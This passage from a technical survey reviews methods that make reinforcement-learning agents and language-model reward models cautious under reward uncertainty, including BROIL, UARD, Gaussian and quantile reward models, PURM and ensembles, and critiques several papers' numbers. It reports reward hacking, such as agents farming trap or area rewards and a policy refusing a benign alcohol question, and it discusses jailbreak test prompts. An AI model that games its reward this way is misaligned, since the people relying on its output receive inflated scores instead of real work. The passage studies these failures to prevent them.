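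One of their tests uses a factory machine with four stages of aging. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing has a low expected cost but a chance of a very high cost that grows as the machine ages. The agent has no demonstrations, only 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior, and it guards against the worst 1%. At w = 1 it never replaces parts. At w = 0 it always replaces them in the last stage and chooses at random whether to replace them in the two middle stages. Randomizing spreads the risk across two uncertain costs, as Markowitz's investor spreads money across securities. Intermediate weights give up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

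Another test uses a grid of white and red cells and a demonstration that stays on white and ends at an exit. The demonstration doesn't show what to do in one corner, where the shortest route crosses red cells. At w = 1 the agent takes the shortcut. Surprisingly, it also crosses a red cell at w = 0, because the worst 5% of candidate reward functions penalize white cells heavily too, so a long detour over white scores poorly.

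Subtracting the demonstrator's return from ρ under each reward function makes the agent at w = 0 avoid red cells completely. The demonstrator also did badly under the candidates that make white cells costly, so those candidates no longer dominate the worst 5%. Entering red cells remains risky because the demonstrator never entered them.

Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies by their returns across the posterior over reward functions, without fixing a true reward. BROIL did better than a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one, but it had optimized for that same posterior, so the comparison is evidence that the optimization works but not that the posterior contains the right reward. Brown and colleagues also say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

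### A policy-gradient version

The linear program requires a list of discrete states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL. In each iteration, the algorithm

1. runs the current policy and records its trajectories,
2. scores every trajectory under each of N sampled reward functions,
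3. averages these scores to estimate the policy's return under each function, and finds the threshold that separates the worst fraction α,
4. updates the policy with a gradient that gives extra weight to the functions at or below the threshold.

The gradient weight of reward function i, which has posterior probability pᵢ, is

$$p_i\left(w + \frac{1-w}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\rho(\pi,r_i)\le q\big]\right)$$

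where q is the threshold and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With ten equally likely functions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the two functions under which the policy does worst get a weight of 0.3 each, and the other eight get 0.05 each. As the policy improves under those two, others may take their place. Every trajectory contributes to the update, unlike in the ordinary CVaR gradient. The extra cost is computation, since the agent collects no additional data.

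Javed and colleagues first tested the algorithm with priors they chose. In one task, a simulated robot could save time by crossing gray terrain. Crossing added 5 to the reward on average but subtracted 500 with 5% probability. (This follows their description; the sign in their formula is reversed.) With a large w the robot drove straight through, at w = 0.45 it partly avoided the terrain, and with a small w it went almost completely around. Training became unstable near w = 0, where the policy was worse in both expected return and CVaR than the one trained at w = 0.2. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk gave similar results.

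They then used posteriors learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the gray border. Three comparisons leave it unclear whether the demonstrator valued collecting trash or simply being in the white area. In Reacher, a robot arm should touch a target, and the demonstrations never enter a region that sometimes lies in the way during testing. The table shows averages per episode:

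| Method | Objective | Trash collected | Steps in gray | Steps at target | Steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based RL | single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | average over the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| RAIL | CVaR of trajectories under one reward | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| PG-BROIL | average and CVaR over the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

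In TrashBot, the best-fitting reward function had a small positive weight on being in the white area. Javed and colleagues suspect that the policy mostly collected that reward by staying there, which is a simple reward hack. Many other reward functions in the posterior had a negative weight on the white area, so they penalized staying there without collecting trash. Because the reward functions disagreed about the hack, risk aversion discouraged it.

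Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because it uses the same posterior as PG-BROIL and differs only in the objective. RAIL may have done poorly because it addresses risk from random returns rather than from an uncertain reward, but it also learns by imitation and received only the better demonstration of each pair. For TrashBot, Javed and colleagues report results at the best w they found (0.8), which favors PG-BROIL somewhat, though the gap is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.3. The Reacher results come from three training runs and vary widely. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 at its best w, and the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

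*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of caution under one estimate and under many. Two agents plan a car's route from a fixed dataset, and the shortest route crosses a hazard. Both minimize the same CVaR risk, but one uses a single estimate of the crash probability and the other uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions consistent with the data. Before the data contain any crash, the agent with the single estimate takes the shortcut and the agent with the credal set avoids it. Once the crash probability is well known, the shortcut is too risky under the CVaR objective. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies CVaR, but to a posterior over both transition probabilities and rewards.

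### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, doesn't sample reward functions. The method, UARD, measures two kinds of spread and discounts an action's value accordingly. One is the standard deviation σ_m across five estimates of the action's future return, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. The other is the standard deviation σ_h across the ratings of three simulated annotators. The agent picks the action with the highest

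$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the average estimated return, and α and β are weights. With the main settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 12 with both standard deviations at 1 scores 4, and loses to an action worth 6 with a combined spread of 0.2, which scores 5.

The division penalizes uncertainty only when values are positive. An action worth −6 with a combined spread of 1 scores −3, so it beats an action with a certain value of −4, although it is both worse and less certain. Subtracting a constant from all rewards can turn the penalty into a bonus, which is the zero-point problem again. Singha restricts the claims about the score's behavior to positive values. The convergence proof covers a rule that discounts only the immediate reward by a fixed factor, whereas J divides the whole estimated return.

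In the grid tests, the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and trap cells pay 4 although the true objective penalizes them. An agent can collect the trap reward repeatedly. Singha counts visits to traps late in training:

| Grid | Baseline | Baseline's trap visits | UARD's trap visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, one trap | Q-learning | 16.2 | 0 |
| 8×8, two traps | Q-learning | 111 | 14 |
| 10×10, three traps | Q-learning | 141 | 10 |
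| 10×10, three traps | DQN | 4,289.5 | 274.0 |

The claimed 93.6% reduction in hacking comes from the last row. DQN (deep Q-network) is a standard method that learns action values with a neural network. The 10×10 rows are hard to reconcile, because both count visits over the final 100 episodes, but UARD has 10 visits in one and 274 in the other.

Avoiding traps is useful only if the agent still reaches the goal, and judging by the reported rewards, UARD often doesn't. Its 274 trap visits in 100 episodes add about 11 to the average reward per episode, and 80 steps subtract at most 8. An agent that also reached the goal every time would average about 13 or more, but UARD averages 1.23. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding traps.

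The 6×6 results have a similar problem. UARD's true return is −4.0, exactly the total penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal, while its observed return of 9.1 is what an agent would get by walking directly to the goal. These returns differ by 13.1, but Singha reports a gap of 3.2 and uses it to claim a 95.9% improvement in alignment.

### Annotators who disagree at the traps

The simulated annotators disagree at the traps because Singha programmed them to. According to the paper's appendix, each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one annotator and 0.3 for another. For the third it is 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The spread of the ratings thus marks the traps for UARD, and the baselines receive no such signal. If the true reward penalizes traps, averaging the three ratings would have exposed them without any discounting.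 (The main text describes the annotators differently, with one who consistently finds the traps moderately appealing.)

With this noise, σ_h would typically be about 0.6 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere. Discounting by σ_h alone would multiply values by about 0.62 at traps and 0.82 elsewhere, which changes the agent's choice only if the trap's value is less than about 1.3 times that of the alternative. Repeated trap visits yield several times as much reward as the goal, so most of the discount must come from σ_m. The component tests are consistent with this. Discounting by σ_m alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, discounting by σ_h alone reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to about 0. Measuring the uncertainty without discounting left between 13.5 and 14.8 visits.

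Singha also tested UARD on two simulated walking robots from the MuJoCo physics suite. In Walker2d, the baselines reached returns of about 350, while UARD stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the aligned level because a separate policy, trained with a penalty on jerky joint movements, averaged 108.3. But this judges alignment only by how close a policy's return is to that level. A robot that walks smoothly and one that has learned little could both score 110, and a return of 350 doesn't prove that a policy exploits the simulator.

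The method rests on an explicit assumption. If Δ is the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward for an action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

where f increases with both kinds of uncertainty. Large errors can then occur only where the measured uncertainty is large. The grid experiment satisfies this by construction, at least for σ_h. Singha acknowledges that biased human feedback could cause systematic errors that are hard to detect.

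Suppose instead that a trap fools all three annotators equally, so that σ_h is only 0.1. The five return estimates are all learned from the same observed reward, so they converge on the trap's high value as the agent gains experience. UARD then keeps about 91% of that value, and the agent exploits the trap almost as readily as it would without the discount. However, a correct reward that annotators dispute stays discounted permanently, so the agent may avoid something its designers want.

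The Lavaland robot's uncertainty doesn't fade in this way, because the robot treats the proxy reward as evidence only about the training environment. Driving over lava and collecting that reward would give the robot no new information about what Alice wants. In UARD, every visit to a trap counts in the return estimates as further evidence that the trap gives a reward of 4.

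## Learning the mean and variance of a reward from human comparisons

The simulated annotators in Singha's grid experiment rated every action with a number, so the agent could measure how much their ratings varied. Most preference datasets contain only choices between two responses, often with just one person's choice per pair. A reward model can still learn this variation from choices if it outputs a mean and a variance for each response. Training adjusts the two until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

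### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the basic model in 1927. A person's impression of a response is a random draw from a normal distribution, and each response has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. To compare A with B, the person draws an impression of each and picks the response with the better one. If the draws are independent, their difference is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B², so

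$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The Bradley-Terry model also follows from random impressions, but their randomness has the same size for every response. Suppose the long necklace answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the short one has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference then has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.02, and 75% of people pick the long answer.

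Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, call this a Gaussian reward model and describe a typical way to build one. A language model without its output layer maps the prompt and response to a vector. One linear layer, called a head, turns the vector into μ. Another head produces a number, which the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), converts to a positive value, σ². Predicting the variance adds almost no computation because both heads share the same language model.

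If a share c of the annotators chose A, and P is the predicted probability of that choice, the loss for the pair is

$$-\,c\log P \;-\; (1-c)\log(1-P)$$

which is lowest at P = c. With a single annotator, c is 0 or 1. Raising either variance moves P toward 50%. This reduces the loss on pairs that the model predicts wrongly and increases it on pairs that it predicts correctly, so training widens σ for the kinds of responses whose comparisons are hard to predict.

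A response's win rates against different opponents also provide information about its variance. Suppose a response has a mean reward of 0, and two opponents have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. If the response also has a standard deviation of 1, it wins 76% of comparisons with the weaker opponent and 24% with the stronger one. If its standard deviation is 3, it wins 62% and 38%. A divisive response therefore loses to worse responses and beats better ones more often than a less divisive response with the same mean. But many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so each response has only one opponent, and the network has to combine evidence from similar responses to other prompts.

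### What comparisons leave open

Fitting these predictions perfectly would not determine μ and σ. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant c scales both the numerator and the denominator of Thurstone's formula by c, so every predicted choice stays the same. Fang and colleagues state this *non-identifiability* formally, along with the well-known fact that adding a constant to all the means leaves the predictions unchanged. Since people compare only responses to the same prompt, both constants can differ between prompts.

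The choice of c matters when a developer penalizes variance. With λ = 0.5, the long necklace answer scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the short one scores 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28. Tripling the means and standard deviations gives the long answer a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and the short one 0.9 and 0.6. The model still predicts that 75% of people pick the long answer, but the penalized scores become −1.5 and 0.72, so the short answer ranks higher. A penalty on the standard deviation would keep the same ranking within each prompt, because μ − kσ also triples.

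An evenly split vote still doesn't show whether people are divided or indifferent, because the Gaussian model predicts 50% at any variance when the means are equal. The model also assumes that a person's impressions of two responses are independent. But someone who wants a numbered list of factors will probably like the long necklace answer more than average and the short one less. Comparisons depend only on the difference between the two impressions, and the model splits the variance of that difference into one variance for each response, as if the impressions were unrelated.

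Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general limit. They describe a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The majority slightly prefers other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while the minority badly needs this information. Suppose four students in five lose 0.1 when the chatbot mentions the grant and one in five gains 5. The average gain is 0.92. If the minority gained only 0.1, the average would be −0.06, but the comparisons would be the same, with 80% against mentioning the grant. No method can recover the average in all such cases from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A Gaussian model can estimate it only because it assumes the impressions are normally distributed.

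The standard Bradley-Terry model has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, it ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called Borda count. How strongly the minority needs a response does not affect this ranking.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity of scale by adding information about individual responses. They fix two quality thresholds, τ₁ and a higher one, τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a person's impression of a response is above each. In the Gaussian model

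$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k), the distance from the threshold to the mean in standard deviations. This leaves two linear equations, μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one from the other eliminates μ, and the solution is

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

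If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people place the long necklace answer above the lower threshold and 50% above the upper one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ = 2/(1 − 0) = 2 and μ = −1 + 2 = 1. If the short answer gets 98% and 50% instead, z₁ is about 2, which gives σ = 1 and again μ = 1. Doubling the long answer's mean and standard deviation would now change the predictions, to 77% above the lower threshold and 60% above the upper one. The distance between the thresholds sets the unit of reward, and using the same thresholds for every prompt removes the arbitrary offsets.

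A single threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the variance. If we know only that half of all people place an answer above 1, its mean is 1, but its variance could be any positive value. Two thresholds very close together are almost as bad, because z₁ and z₂ are then nearly equal and a small error in either one changes σ a lot.

In practice nobody has measured these percentages. Each response gets one label, which places it below both thresholds, between them or above both, and the network learns the probabilities from many similar responses. The training loss is the loss on comparisons plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy on these *anchor labels*. On 10,000 simulated comparisons with known means and variances, the method recovered both well, while a Gaussian model without anchor labels did not.

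### Where the anchor labels come from

For real responses, Fang and colleagues got anchor labels from models instead of people. One version used scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters. The others used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rated every response from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factual correctness and conciseness. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores served as thresholds.

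These labels don't fit the theory well. The proof assumes that a label reflects the same kind of random impression as a comparison, so a divisive answer sometimes falls above a threshold and sometimes below it. An automatic scorer gives each answer one score, so its label never varies. A network that predicted the scorer perfectly would match all the anchor labels with a variance near zero, however much people disagreed. The learned variance is therefore a compromise between human disagreement in the comparisons and the network's difficulty in predicting the scorer.

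The comparisons consisted of about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM, where the "annotators" are ten reward models. The team trained on the share of votes for each response and discarded evenly split pairs, which probably removed some of the most divisive ones.

RewardBench is a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows accuracy on it for Gaussian models with 3 billion parameters, together with the accuracy of the scorers that supplied the labels:

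| Source of anchor labels | Accuracy of the source | Model trained on MultiPref | Model trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.1% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Anchor labels helped in every row. But they contain the judgments of models that were more accurate than the one being trained, and none of the baselines received them, so the improvement may come from this extra supervision rather than a better estimate of the variance. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same labels would have separated the two explanations. The results don't look like simple copying, though, since the HelpSteer3 model trained with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself.

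The gains also depend on the dataset and model size. The 8-billion-parameter Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.2% without anchor labels and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref scored 60.9% without the labels and 60.5% to 61.3% with them.

To test the effect on policies, Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref as proxies and UltraRM-13b, a public 13-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward model. A 1-billion-parameter policy answered 500 prompts. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 64, the models with anchor labels picked responses with higher gold scores than the baselines did, and the Skywork version did best. In PPO, policies trained against the plain Gaussian model or a Bradley-Terry model fit to majority votes soon lost gold reward, while the gold reward of policies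 trained against the models with anchor labels stayed high. Fang and colleagues report these results only as curves.

Fang and colleagues also ranked responses by a quantile of the predicted distribution, μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ. A q below one half subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so at q = 0.1 the score is μ − 1.28σ. Ranking by lower quantiles selected responses with higher average gold scores, which is direct evidence that the learned spread is useful for selection. But the search used only 64 samples, compared with 60,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Fang and colleagues describe the quantile score only for best-of-n, so the stability in PPO may come from a more accurate mean.

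### Hidden context and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional models to detect what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood, or instructions. Their mean-and-variance model uses Thurstone's formula. Their categorical model instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward levels, so it can represent a distribution with two peaks. In the categorical model, the probability of preferring A to B is the chance that a level drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, plus half the chance of a tie.

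Their main test used training data from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction used for each comparison. The two instructions conflict on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, because the harmful answer is often the more helpful one.

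The researchers paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of known jailbreak prompts and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
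| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the 1% quantile more than halved the categorical model's failures without reducing its accuracy. Part of this improvement only offset a disadvantage, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranking by the mean. The percentages in the table are consistent with 187 pairs of responses. If there were 187, the mean-and-variance model at the 1% quantile beat the standard model by nine pairs, and the categorical model beat it by 22. The researchers didn't train a policy on these scores, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained to produce responses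 that score well at the 1% quantile.

Another advantage of the quantile over the mean in a categorical model is that its ranking of responses doesn't depend on the spacing between levels. Training uses only the order of the levels, so the comparisons don't require even spacing. Suppose a harmful response has half its probability at level 1 and half at level 9, while the safe one is always at level 4. With even spacing, the means are 5 and 4, so the harmful response ranks higher. If the top level were worth 6.5, the harmful response would have a mean of 3.75 and rank lower, although the predicted choices would be the same. Under any spacing, the 1% quantile is at level 1 for the harmful response and level 4 for the safe one.

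Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in reward the responses explain. They divided the variance of the predicted means by that variance plus the average predicted variance. This ratio was 0.89 for the mean-and-variance model trained on helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together, so it reflected the mixed instructions even though the model was given no information about them. For the categorical model, the ratios were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the mean-and-variance model trained on mixed data and the categorical model trained only on harmlessness both scored 0.53, the ratio is mainly useful for comparing models of the same type.

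### Quantiles fitted to ratings

If annotators give numerical ratings, a reward model can learn quantiles without assuming any shape for the distribution. For a rating y and a predicted α-quantile q, quantile regression minimizes the average of

$$\alpha\,\max(y-q,\,0) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\max(q-y,\,0)$$

With α = 0.1, the loss for predicting a point too high is nine times the loss for predicting a point too low, so the average loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie below the prediction.

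Suppose eight of ten people rate an answer 4 and two rate it 1. The 10% quantile is 1 and the median is 4. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Its 1% quantile is about 0.6, which is lower than any rating given.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applies this method to language models. The model learns quantiles for separate attributes, such as helpfulness, from datasets that contain ratings. It then combines the attributes into one distribution, using weights that depend on the prompt. The rating scale provides a unit for the reward, which comparisons do not. Dorka reports higher accuracy on RewardBench than comparable models with a single score. In a reinforcement learning test, a risk-averse score based on the distribution led to fewer extremely negative responses. This result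 concerns the low end of the scores and doesn't show whether the high scores were correct.

### A penalty for overlap

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, put a learned distribution directly into PPO. Their model, PURM, also outputs a mean and a standard deviation, but it averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the uncertain rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\big)$$

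The σ(z) in the expectation is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model. Its scale is fixed, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by a constant changes the predictions. In practice, this may do little to help separate the mean from the standard deviation, because different combinations can predict nearly the same preferences. A mean gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 0 predicts a 73% preference, and a mean gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.8 predicts the same to within about a percentage point.

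Sun and colleagues don't use σ itself as the penalty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution can still be a clear case if its mean is far from those of other responses. Their penalty instead measures how much the response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-d^2/(4s^2)}$$

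Here d is the difference between the two means and s² is the sum of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. During PPO, the algorithm stores the means and standard deviations of earlier responses. It averages a new response's overlap with them to get u, and trains on μ − λu with λ = 10.

The overlap penalty behaves very differently from a variance penalty. Imagine that all the stored responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

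| New response | Overlap u | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, σ = 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| μ = 0, σ = 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| μ = 4, σ = 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| μ = −4, σ = 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

When two responses have the same mean score, the one with the less certain score gets a higher reward. Raising the mean from 0 to 4 raises the reward by 12.6, so the penalty magnifies unusually high scores, including any that are wrong. Even a response that scores 4 below the others gets a higher reward than a typical one. In practice, stored responses differ from one another, which weakens these effects, but the formula still gives higher rewards to responses whose scores are far from the rest.

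In the experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters was trained on four public datasets and used to train a policy with 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the policy's win rate rose from 14.6% to a peak of 49.1% at step 640 and then declined. With PURM, it peaked at 54.7% at step 960. The best ensemble method, which used the lowest reward from five models, peaked at 50.3% at step 896.

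The higher win rate is stronger evidence of less hacking than the later peak, which could just mean slower learning. Sample answers also suggest less hacking. When asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model called the question inappropriate, while the PURM policy discussed recommended limits. Sun and colleagues attribute the refusals to reward hacking.

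The result rests on one run per method, without error bars. Each reported win rate is also the highest among many checkpoints, which can bias it upward (the optimizer's curse), and the paper compares several values of λ for PURM. With λ = 0, performance was close to the Bradley-Terry model's, so the penalty evidently helped in this run. Replacing the overlap with σ worked less well, as did sampling the reward from its distribution. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

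The researchers ran two further tests of whether the overlap reflects uncertainty. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as expected if the model becomes confident in the opposite preference. The overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and texts in Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat. The spread of an ensemble's scores showed neither pattern.

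The average overlap also rises when a model gives all responses similar means, even if σ stays the same. Both tests may therefore show only that the model separates responses less clearly when its labels are noisy or the text is unfamiliar. A response that successfully hacks the reward model gets an unusually high score, so its overlap would be low.

### What the learned variance measures

A network fitted with any of these losses estimates mainly aleatoric variance, which comes from real differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their models aren't meant to capture uncertainty from limited data, and that the distributions they predict need not shrink to a point even with infinite data.

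A learned variance can therefore be large even where more comparisons would not improve the reward model. Even if thousands of comparisons establish exactly how divided people are over the long necklace answer, a variance penalty still lowers its reward. The policy might then move to an inoffensive answer that nobody strongly likes. Designers may want that, but they would be deciding whose preferences count, not correcting for errors in the reward model.

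The variance can also be small where the reward model is badly wrong. Suppose the training data contain answers of up to 400 words, and annotators nearly always preferred the longer one. A network might learn a mean of one point per 100 words and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the policy then pads an answer to 1,500 words, the network may extrapolate to a mean of 15 with the same standard deviation, so the penalty at λ = 0.5 is only 0.045. The training loss covers only responses in the data, so it doesn't require a large variance for answers longer than any the annotators saw.

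Disagreement and error sometimes coincide. The harmful responses in the jailbreak test were divisive, and most designers would also call a high score for them a mistake. Annotators may also split over answers that are hard to judge, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. The advantage of low quantiles in Fang and colleagues' best-of-n test could come from cases like these, or from the scale problem. In a comparison, μ and σ affect the prediction only through a ratio, so a network that overestimates a response's σ will tend to overestimate its lead in μ over the other response too, and subtracting a multiple of σ reduces that lead.

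A more direct test would check whether the responses a policy produces during training have a larger predicted variance when their proxy reward exceeds their gold reward by more. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report this test.

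## Measuring and penalizing disagreement among reward models

A network that predicts its own variance can give a wrong score with low predicted variance to an answer unlike any in its training data. An *ensemble* estimates this epistemic uncertainty from the spread of scores across several reward models trained for the same task. The models should agree on a response's score if the training comparisons determine it, but otherwise each model extrapolates differently.

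A linear reward model shows how the gaps arise. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and each training run starts from random weights. Training changes the weights only along feature differences between compared responses. If one feature records the language of the answer, and every comparison pairs two answers in the same language, training never changes that feature's weight. Each model keeps its random starting value for that weight, so the models' scores diverge when the policy switches to French.

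### What the members share and what they cost

Coste and colleagues trained all the members of each ensemble on the same data with the same settings, and varied only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons, while the underlying language model starts out identical in every member. Some developers also draw a different sample of comparisons for each member, but Coste and colleagues avoided this because models trained on less data did worse.

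Ensemble members can differ more if their language models also come from separate pretraining runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) in which differences that existed before reward-model training were more useful than those that arose only during it. But pretraining several language models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one several times.

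Even without separate pretraining, a full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for the reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured this for an ensemble of four models with 1.1 billion parameters each. Training took about four hours instead of one, and scoring a batch of 32 answers took 1,544 milliseconds instead of 382.

Sharing one language model among several output layers, or *heads*, avoids most of this extra memory and computation. According to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model take up about 90 GB, while one Gemma model with ten heads takes up 9.34 GB. Each head has only 2,048 weights, and a single pass through the language model produces all ten scores. But the heads all use the same features, so if the language model represents a sound argument and a fluent but unsound one in nearly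 the same way, each head will give the two nearly the same score.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble can then store one shared language model and, for each member, a small set of corrections called an *adapter*. Each member computes its own features, but scoring a response still takes one pass per member.

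A *Bayesian last layer* needs no ensemble. The score is θᵀz, where z is the language model's feature vector for the prompt and response. With a normal prior on θ, the approximate posterior standard deviation of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = cI + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, c is the precision of the prior, and wᵢ is a weight that reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the predicted choice is even. Suppose a thousand comparisons differ by 1 in one feature and only four differ by 1 in another. With c = 1 and all weights at 1/4, the standard deviation per unit is 0.06 for the common feature and 0.71 for the rare one. This is the same behavior as in the large-sample formula for linear rewards, with a prior for the directions that the data leave out.

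### How precise the spread is

Most ensembles are small, so the variance of their scores is a rough estimate. For K normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K−1)), which is 71% for five members and still 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. With five members and a true variance of 1, the estimate falls between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases.

Search makes the imprecision worse because it can find responses on which the members happen to agree. With five members, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance for about 1.8% of responses. If a best-of-n search draws 12,500 equally uncertain responses, about 220 will look almost certain. With twenty members, fewer than one response in a million would. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across responses. A real network makes similar errors on similar responses, but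 the bias is in the same direction.

Even a precise spread doesn't equal the error of the ensemble's mean. Suppose each member's score has error variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Afrin and Shihab give the error variance of the mean and the average disagreement (the variance across members) as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

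For five members and σ = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When the reward models' errors are independent, averaging removes most of the error, and the disagreement is about four times the error variance that remains, so a variance penalty tends to be too strong. When the errors are mostly shared, averaging removes little of the error, and the disagreement is less than a tenth of the error variance, so the penalty tends to be too weak.

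The arbitrary offsets in Bradley-Terry scores distort the spread further unless the developer removes them first.

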